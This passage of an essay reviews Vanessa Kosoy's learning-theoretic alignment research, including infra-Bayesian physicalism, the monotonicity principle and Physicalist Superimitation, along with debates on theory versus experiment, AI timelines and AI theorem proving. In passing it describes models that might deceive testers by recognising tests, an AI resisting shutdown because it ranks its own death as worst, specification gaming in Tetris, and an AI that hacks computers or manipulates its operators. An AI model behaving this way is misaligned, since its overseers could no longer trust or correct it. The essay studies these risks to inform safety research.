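This resolves the towel puzzle, because the camera has no special place in physics. A hypothesis that made an exception for black pixels would have to specify the agent itself, which takes roughly as many bits as the agent's source code. The simulators lose their initial advantage too. Kosoy and Appel say that such attacks remain possible but that the malign hypotheses are no longer overwhelmingly likely. The agent can also reason about its origins, because a hypothesis influences its choices more if the agent's program is likely to run in the world that hypothesis describes.

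Filan pointed out that this test can't distinguish a universe with one copy of you from a universe with ten. Kosoy agreed, and said that the number of copies isn't well defined. An AI running on two servers in different rooms looks like two copies. But if you put the servers side by side, and then replace them with one machine that computes every byte twice to guard against cosmic rays, it is hard to say when two copies became one. For her agent, the universe either runs the agent's program on a given input or it doesn't. There can be two copies in the sense that the universe may run the program on two different inputs, such as a red room and a green room.

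If someone might be simulating the agent with false memories, the agent can't safely learn from anything it remembers. Kosoy and Appel therefore hold the agent responsible only for what it does when the world has really run its program at each earlier step. They call this definition tentative.

The agent's loss function (a utility function with the sign reversed) also changes. It now depends on which programs are running and what they output, so the agent can care about people it will never see. But the agent also has to accept that a simulation of something is as good as the thing itself. When Filan asked about a quantum universe that simulates a classical one and a classical universe that simulates a quantum one, Kosoy confirmed that the agent couldn't prefer either to the other.

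### The monotonicity principle

The agent's values must also satisfy the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make the world worse by those values. Kosoy called this restriction "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework". Suppose the agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Then it can't rank any outcome below seeing neither or above seeing both. If some program is a mind in agony, the agent can't prefer that the program not run.

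The restriction comes from the words "at least" in the screen example. Any description of the world may be coarse, and a finer one might reveal more programs. For example, some structure beneath the quantum fields could encode suffering people. The agent can therefore be certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't. When the agent is uncertain, the worst-case rule makes it assume whichever is worse. If its loss is 10 when the mind in agony is running and 0 otherwise, its worst case is 10 whatever it does, so this preference has no effect on its choices.

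Such an agent can't consider any world worse than nothing existing. If the agent is selfish, its own death is the worst possible outcome, which makes it harder to get it to accept being shut down. Human preferences don't seem to work like this, and Kosoy and Appel offered four possible explanations. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, or the formalism may be wrong somewhere. An apparent preference for death may be doubt about whether death is the end. Or perhaps people should accept the strange consequences.

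They also argued that the harm to alignment might be small. An AI that adopted a user's values in this distorted form would mostly go wrong when it had to choose between the destruction of everything and something even worse, and by then a lot must have gone wrong already. This seems too optimistic, because an AI that simulated people in detail while planning could not count their pain as a harm.

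*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction. The revision comes from inside the project, since Ogren is married to Kosoy and credits her with all the mathematics. The new "conservative" bridge transform starts from the members of the old set in which the physical world fixes as few facts about programs as possible. Roughly, a program now counts as running only if the hypothesis gives a reason it must run. The agent can be sure that the mind in agony isn't running, and can act to prevent it from running.

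Learning more about the world should rule possibilities out and never add new ones. The old transform meets this requirement, but the new one doesn't. In Ogren's counterexample, there are two possible assignments of outputs, which can stand for one program that outputs 1 or 2, and the world has only one possible physical state. An agent that knows nothing about how the program and the world are related concludes confidently that the program isn't running. If it then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running, which it had just ruled out. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar workaround in 2021, called it cheap, and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Kosoy still thinks the old principle captures something true about learning, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't.

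### What episode 14 left open

When she spoke to Filan, Kosoy had no loss bounds, which are physicalism's counterpart to regret bounds. She expected to get some simple ones, such as a bound showing that if a harmless experiment would reveal which universe the agent is in, the agent does as well as if it had known from the start. About a year after the 2021 post, she reported little progress on physicalism because she had been working on bandits. In 2025, Ogren still described the missing learning theory as the biggest hole. Kosoy has sketched a definition of learning for physicalist agents, which gives her something precise to prove but is not itself a bound. Because of traps, the definition doesn't require the agent to learn about the physical world in general, only to learn about mathematics by running programs.

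She also conjectured that physicalist agents in the same universe would have to agree. This would be a version of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, which says that two people who start from the same prior and know each other's conclusions can't go on disagreeing. Agents whose priors describe only their own observations don't share a prior in this sense, so an AI could become certain that it is in a simulation while its user has no reason to think so. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists the conjecture among its open problems. Later notes on that list point to solutions for several of the other problems, but not for this one.

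Kosoy's account of quantum mechanics is the most developed. In the textbook view, the Copenhagen interpretation, a measurement collapses the quantum state to a single result, and the Born rule gives the probability of each possible result. Quantum mechanics gives no joint probabilities for quantities that can't be measured together, such as position and momentum. Kosoy proposed applying the Born rule to every quantity separately, with complete Knightian uncertainty about how they are correlated. In the worst case, the universe then runs as few programs as possible. She told Filan that she believed the usual predictions would follow and that "there's no multiverse here", but that she had only sketched the proof.

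*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024), written with her mentorship, works this out for a toy agent that records its observations on a memory tape. The multiverse returns in this model, because even with a single quantum bit, two copies of the agent that saw different results can both exist. The probabilities don't match the textbook ones exactly, but they match approximately at the extremes. If the Born rule makes a set of observations very likely, some copy of the agent almost certainly makes one of them. Over a long run, the policies that are best on the textbook view are also best here.

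The theory also specifies how to act in cases where the textbook view is unclear. In the Wigner's friend thought experiment, a friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory while Wigner, outside, treats the whole laboratory as one quantum system. If the friend assumes that her measurement caused a collapse, she can mispredict what Wigner will see and choose the wrong action, whereas a physicalist agent in her place chooses correctly.

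In a comment on the post, Kosoy called the work a milestone and said she hadn't been sure beforehand that it would succeed. But the proofs of the quantum results use the original bridge transform, and she noted that someone needs to check them again for the non-monotonic version, which is the one that lets an agent have preferences against suffering.

### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy's main proposal for applying the theory to alignment is Physicalist Superimitation, which grew out of an earlier version called PreDCA. The AI first uses the bridge transform to work out which programs the world is running. It then finds agents among them using a measure of intelligence from the 2021 post, based on how rarely a randomly chosen policy would do as well at a given goal. If one policy in 1,024 does as well, the score is ten bits. Next, the AI identifies its users as agents whose choices could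 have prevented it from running. It infers their goals, favouring simple goals that their behaviour serves unusually well, and pursues those goals with its own greater abilities. Every physicalist agent's loss function is about programs and their outputs, so the AI can adopt a user's goals even though its sensors and actions are quite different from the user's.

The proposal assumes that users are physicalist agents, and Kosoy isn't sure that humans are. She has described a variant in which the AI privileges the user's point of view. This brings back bridge rules for the user, and with them the risk that the AI will believe a far-fetched simulation hypothesis. She argues that the user would find the same hypothesis just as compelling, so the AI and the user would at least agree about it.

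## The case for theory before experiment, and whether there is time for it

Physicalist Superimitation is a plan for a kind of AI that nobody can build yet, so nobody can test it. Kosoy explained why she works so far ahead of experiment mainly in her interview with Petillo, and much less on *AXRP*. The Petillo interview seems to date from late 2023, since she called her 2023 agenda recent and said the war had made her postpone bringing interns to Israel.

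Kosoy wanted alignment research to include both theory and experiment. Ideally, she said, theorists would explain the phenomena that experiments produce and tell experimenters which questions to ask. She saw very little of this happening in 2023. One exception was singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn. She hoped to have an experimental group of her own one day, but she thought additional effort should go to theory because it had fallen behind.

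### Why a trend is not enough

Petillo asked why researchers shouldn't just collect data on the systems people use, find patterns, and revise their theories when new data prove them wrong. Kosoy replied that "you cannot reliably extrapolate from empirical research without having an underlying theory". A system's behaviour may change abruptly at a point that researchers couldn't predict from the trend, or developers may switch to different algorithms, and it may be too late by the time anyone corrects the trend line.

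Suppose testers catch one generation of models deceiving them in 8 per cent of trials, the next in 4 per cent and the next in 2 per cent. The rate could be falling because training is making the models more honest, or because the models are getting better at recognizing tests. Another experiment could separate the two explanations, but someone has to think of both before designing it.

Petillo suggested climate change as an example of a disaster that people can foresee from present evidence. Kosoy liked the comparison because climate science has a foundation that AI lacks. Climate scientists have physics, planetary science and computer simulations, so they know why carbon dioxide warms the planet and are uncertain mainly about how much. If climate change were like AI, she said, people would know only that carbon dioxide and temperature rise together, and could argue forever that something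 else was causing the warming.

Critics can point out that the physics in climate models came from centuries of experiment. They can also cite *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, which argues that basically all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often from crude hacks and intuition, so the methods for aligning these systems will probably come the same way.

Kosoy's favourite analogy doesn't settle whether theory should come before experiment. She argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that concepts such as heat, work and entropy make it much easier to think about engines, even if you never calculate anything. But engineers built steam engines for about a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics in the 1820s. They could work this way because a boiler explosion left other engineers alive to build a better boiler.

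### When one error is fatal

Kosoy expects trial and error to work on most of today's problems. In 2023 she gave the examples of false answers and jailbreaks (tricks that get a chatbot to break its rules), which she thought companies would patch well enough to make money. The method fails when the error is a global catastrophe, because "once everyone is dead, the trial is over". Either nobody notices the problem in time, or people notice it but don't know how to fix it and someone goes ahead anyway.

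Kosoy didn't think the world could count on a clear warning. An AI that hacks its way onto other computers or manipulates its operators would be obvious evidence, but she expected to see that only when it was almost too late. Earlier signs are easy to dismiss. One program "won" at Tetris by pausing the game forever, which its designers never intended, but people can discount that example because Tetris is a toy problem. If a theory implied that nearly all learning systems go wrong in a particular way, and real systems then did so, each case would be harder to treat as a quirk. The theory might also show that everything is fine, and she told Petillo that she hoped for a solid argument either way.

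People who favour experiment answer that nobody solves a remote, complicated problem on the first try, so the only hope is to break it into testable parts. In a LessWrong exchange, *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, one side argued that no behavioural test can rule out an AI that behaves well only until it is strong enough to misbehave. The other side granted that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence before one exists, but thought many theorists wrongly conclude that experiments on current systems reveal almost nothing about superintelligence.

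The argument from fatal errors applies to theory too. If the first superintelligent AI follows a design that someone has proved safe, switching it on is also the first full test of the proof's assumptions. Theorists do have a real advantage in that they can list those assumptions and people can test some of them beforehand on weaker systems, but this advantage depends on experiment.

### Doing without data

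Kosoy argued that theorists can begin before the dangerous systems exist because algorithms are mathematical objects, and someone studying an algorithm can work out what it does without the data a physicist would need. She granted that the theory also needs facts about the world the algorithm will operate in, but said that physics and the other sciences may already supply enough of them to answer every question by mathematics alone.

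Her account of deep learning in the same interview makes that hard to believe. Theorems show that training a neural network is infeasible in general, even when the network could represent the correct answer exactly. Since networks nevertheless succeed in practice, the world must have some property that makes it learnable. Kosoy guesses that this property involves compositionality, meaning that the world is made of parts and that one can often treat what happens at different scales separately. Engineers learned that networks work by trying them, not by deducing it from physics. They found many of the details the same way, including the simple activation function called ReLU, which replaced smoother ones.

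So theorists can make progress without new data, but in this case they learned from experiments what they had to explain. Kosoy's research group has since taken up the question, and she lists "compositional learning theory" among its main subjects, along with agents that reason about their own thinking and interactions between several agents. She hopes this theory will show how learners use compositional patterns to learn with exponentially less data and computation, and perhaps explain why deep learning generalizes as it does.

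### Proofs and definitions

Kosoy told Petillo that debates about whether an AI design is safe all come down to "hand waving philosophical arguments". A precise definition of an aligned agent would let researchers prove that a particular algorithm meets it, or at least derive this from well-supported conjectures.

She takes the second option from cryptography. Cryptographers usually can't prove outright that a code is secure, so they prove that breaking it would require solving a mathematical problem that many people have tried and failed to solve efficiently. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains that a safety proof would similarly reduce the question of whether an AI is safe to whether the proof's assumptions are true. Those assumptions could still fail in practice, just as a secure protocol doesn't help someone who uses their birthday as a password. Checking them might take physics,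 cognitive science or evolutionary biology. But Kosoy prefers this to a long informal argument in which any step might be wrong or hide an assumption.

Confidence in cryptographic conjectures comes from years of failed attacks by people motivated to break them. An alignment conjecture, however elegant, has not been tested this way if only a few specialists have read it.

A more basic objection is that there is no procedure for checking whether a definition of "aligned" captures what people want, even though people and computers can check the proofs that rely on it. If the definition leaves something out, a correct proof guarantees the wrong thing. The monotonicity principle in infra-Bayesian physicalism is an example. The mathematics contained no mistake, but the result clashed with what people value.

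One can read that episode in Kosoy's favour, because the principle was exact enough for its absurd consequences to be plain. But a subtler omission could go unnoticed in a definition until someone derived the consequence that revealed it.

### From theory to deep learning

Petillo asked how any of this would help with language models. Kosoy described three routes. Researchers may develop a theory of deep learning, or at least strong conjectures about it, and combine these with her theory of agents to prove things about real systems. Her theory may instead lead to new algorithms that replace deep learning and that people understand from the start. Failing both, engineers could model a practical AI on a toy algorithm that someone has proved to be aligned. Deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will bring, is similarly modelled on a simpler algorithm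 that has a proper mathematical theory.

The first route requires a theory that nobody has yet. The second has to compete with an enormous industry. The third is the easiest to imagine, but the proof would no longer cover the system people actually use. They would have to trust that the analogy holds at a larger scale, which is the kind of extrapolation Kosoy warns against.

Kosoy doesn't start with deep learning because today's algorithms may not be the ones that produce dangerous AI. She also wants the theory to describe humans, since an AI may have to learn human values. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that if nobody understands some aspect of agency, an AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs, and an AI that has it without anyone knowing why or how is probably unaligned.

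The second half of the dilemma assumes that alignment is such a small target that misunderstanding one feature would be enough to miss it. Kosoy told Petillo that enough brute-force search eventually produces capable agents, as evolution did, but nothing draws the search towards human values in particular. When he asked whether training on human data helps, she said it does, but she doubted whether the effect would last in an AI that has to plan far better than any human, because it would be operating far outside its training data. Whether the effect lasts depends on how neural networks generalize, a question that experiments on current models can at least begin to answer.

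### The case for experiment

Ajeya Cotra, known for her forecasts of AI progress, took nearly the opposite view in an online discussion in 2022. She thought the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover was empirical, whether measured by hours or by credit for the result. She was sceptical of most theoretical alignment research she had seen. The main exception was the work of the Alignment Research Center, which she noted her husband had founded. She also admitted that there was much less good empirical work than there could be, partly because many of the people doing it focused on difficulties she considered less central.

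One critic replied that five years of empirical alignment research had mostly made AI more capable. Cotra answered that such work can be valuable without giving outsiders any new insight. Getting AIs to criticize one another's output, for example, looks dull at first, but a company that becomes very good at it would catch dangerous behaviour that human reviewers miss. *What just happened?* (2026) makes a similar charge to the critic's, arguing that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI over the past decade and helped the three leading companies push ahead in the name of safety.

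Theoretical research may also be risky, because it could help people build more powerful AI. Kosoy declined to tell Petillo what might make AI more powerful because she didn't want that information to spread. Her group says that compositional learning theory could lead to algorithms that compete with deep learning, and an efficient new learning algorithm would be useful to people with no interest in alignment.

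Cotra and Kosoy disagree less than it seems, but they do disagree about what the next researcher should work on. Cotra was talking about the total amount of work and Kosoy about where to add more. If nine-tenths of the work should be empirical and 99 per cent of it already is, Cotra is right about the total and the next researcher should still be a theorist. But Cotra also said that, among researchers who share her view of the problem, she tends to be more excited about those who run experiments.

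The argument resumed at the end of 2024, when the alignment theorist John Wentworth published a postmortem of the field. He dismissed nearly all of its research as "streetlighting", meaning that researchers choose problems because they are easy to work on. One reader answered that theorists can't reliably tell whether they are making useful progress. This reader argued that for every simplified model that captures a complicated system, there are a million similar ones that don't, and only testing them against real systems can tell them apart. Another objected that in practice there are usually only a few plausible models, and people can argue about those. String theory also came up as a warning against pursuing beautiful mathematics for too long without experiments.

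Kosoy's comment was more moderate than the essay. She agreed that theorists need a community of their own, but she also considered experiments designed to test theorists' hypotheses worthwhile. She also criticized MIRI, which she had felt uncomfortable doing while it paid her. She thought it had made important progress but given too little attention to earlier research, and that when it "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed.

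This version of her position is easier to defend than the claim that mathematics alone might be enough. It also sets a standard that her own programme has not yet met, because its results so far are theorems.

### Decades or years

Kosoy told Petillo that AI capable of causing an existential catastrophe was realistically "multiple decades" away. She considered a forecast of general AI within ten years a little extreme. Most of her colleagues at MIRI would have disagreed. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median expectation was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one person expecting 52.

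In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) said it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so it made policy and public communication its priorities and called for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It kept some research going, but in a discussion of the June newsletter from MIRI (2024), a staff member wrote that MIRI's leaders no longer had enough hope in agent foundations, Kosoy's field, to keep supporting that work.

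Kosoy objected that even successful regulation only provides more time, and somebody has to use that time. MIRI's plan allows for this, because the halt would last until people understood the problem far better. However, two of MIRI's leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, think humans should first find ways to make themselves more intelligent and leave alignment to their smarter successors.

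Her estimate of several decades now looks much less likely to be right. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at just under 30 per cent, up from about 15. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) still gives four reasons long timelines are possible, and notes that AI struggles to run a business. By the time of Wentworth's postmortem, Kosoy had put more weight on uncertainty. She wrote that people's poor understanding of AI is a good reason for pessimism, but also for uncertainty about everything, including timelines.

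In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy was fairly optimistic that her programme would lead to a solution but already much less sure that it would arrive in time, with most of the work still to do. She proposes adding researchers. She told Petillo that the main bottleneck was a shortage of theorists, and in the agenda she disputes Soares's claim that adding people to an alignment programme doesn't help much. She says hers has plenty of well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel.

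Her group, CORAL, hasn't been able to try this on any scale. In an undated request on the funding site Manifund, Kosoy describes a team of two, herself and Appel, that had spent about $400,000 in the past year. She asked for money to hire a third researcher for about a year, and raised nothing. The group's funders have included ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, and MIRI, through a grant to Kosoy personally. Getting from her first hopes for bandits to an efficient algorithm for one special case took from 2021 to 2026. At that pace, a two-person group won't finish a theory of agents this decade.

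It isn't clear that a larger field would finish the theory in time. Kosoy thinks most contributors need the skills of someone with a doctorate or more, and in her request she lists failing to find a suitable person as one of the main risks. A participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a discussion from 2026, doubted that directing people to the problem works at all, and thought that even three times as much alignment research as the past two decades had produced wouldn't come close to solving it. Another reader, commenting under MIRI's announcement, was more hopeful. This reader estimated that only ten or twenty people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and argued that conceptual progress can come suddenly, as it did with Einstein after physicists had spent decades looking for the ether.

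Theoretical alignment research shows some signs of growth. Kosoy wanted theorists to have their own conferences, academic labs and perhaps journals. She now sits on the senior editorial board of the Alignment Journal, which publishes research on the scientific foundations of understanding and steering AI and pays its reviewers.

### Machines that prove theorems

AI may bring a much larger change in the supply of theorists. In October 2026, OpenAI published manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Later that month, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991, and within a day had the proof in a form that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra has also contributed to Kosoy's field by improving the regret bound in her paper with Pathak.

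If machines can prove hard theorems, a theorist who has stated a conjecture precisely may learn within days whether it is true. Kosoy's way of working should benefit more than most, because each assumption she removes requires a new proof. A machine could also search a proposed definition for absurd consequences, which would have quickly revealed problems like the monotonicity principle. It could also try to refute conjectures about alignment as persistently as people try to break codes.

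Finding the right definitions is a different task from working on problems that people supply, which is what the October model did. It was given about 4,000 of them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. A month earlier, in *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said the models of the time were still bad at building theories and identifying the right questions. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls one of his own theorems, which he knew was true as soon as he conceived of it. Stating it exactly and proving it were both straightforward. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding.

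Alignment theory depends on that part of the work more than most mathematics does, because nobody has yet stated its main theorem. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a 2026 discussion, one researcher reported that AI had dramatically sped up the group's coding but was otherwise still mostly a better search engine. That may change quickly, but for now AI helps most with well-posed problems, the kind Kosoy had hoped to give to newly recruited mathematicians. People who can pose those problems are still as scarce as before.

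Faster mathematics also helps the people building more powerful AI, so it doesn't necessarily give theorists more time relative to them. Handing the definitions to AI as well would bring back the original problem, because that AI might be misaligned. A simple program can check every step of its proofs, but people have to judge for themselves whether its definition of "aligned" is the right one.
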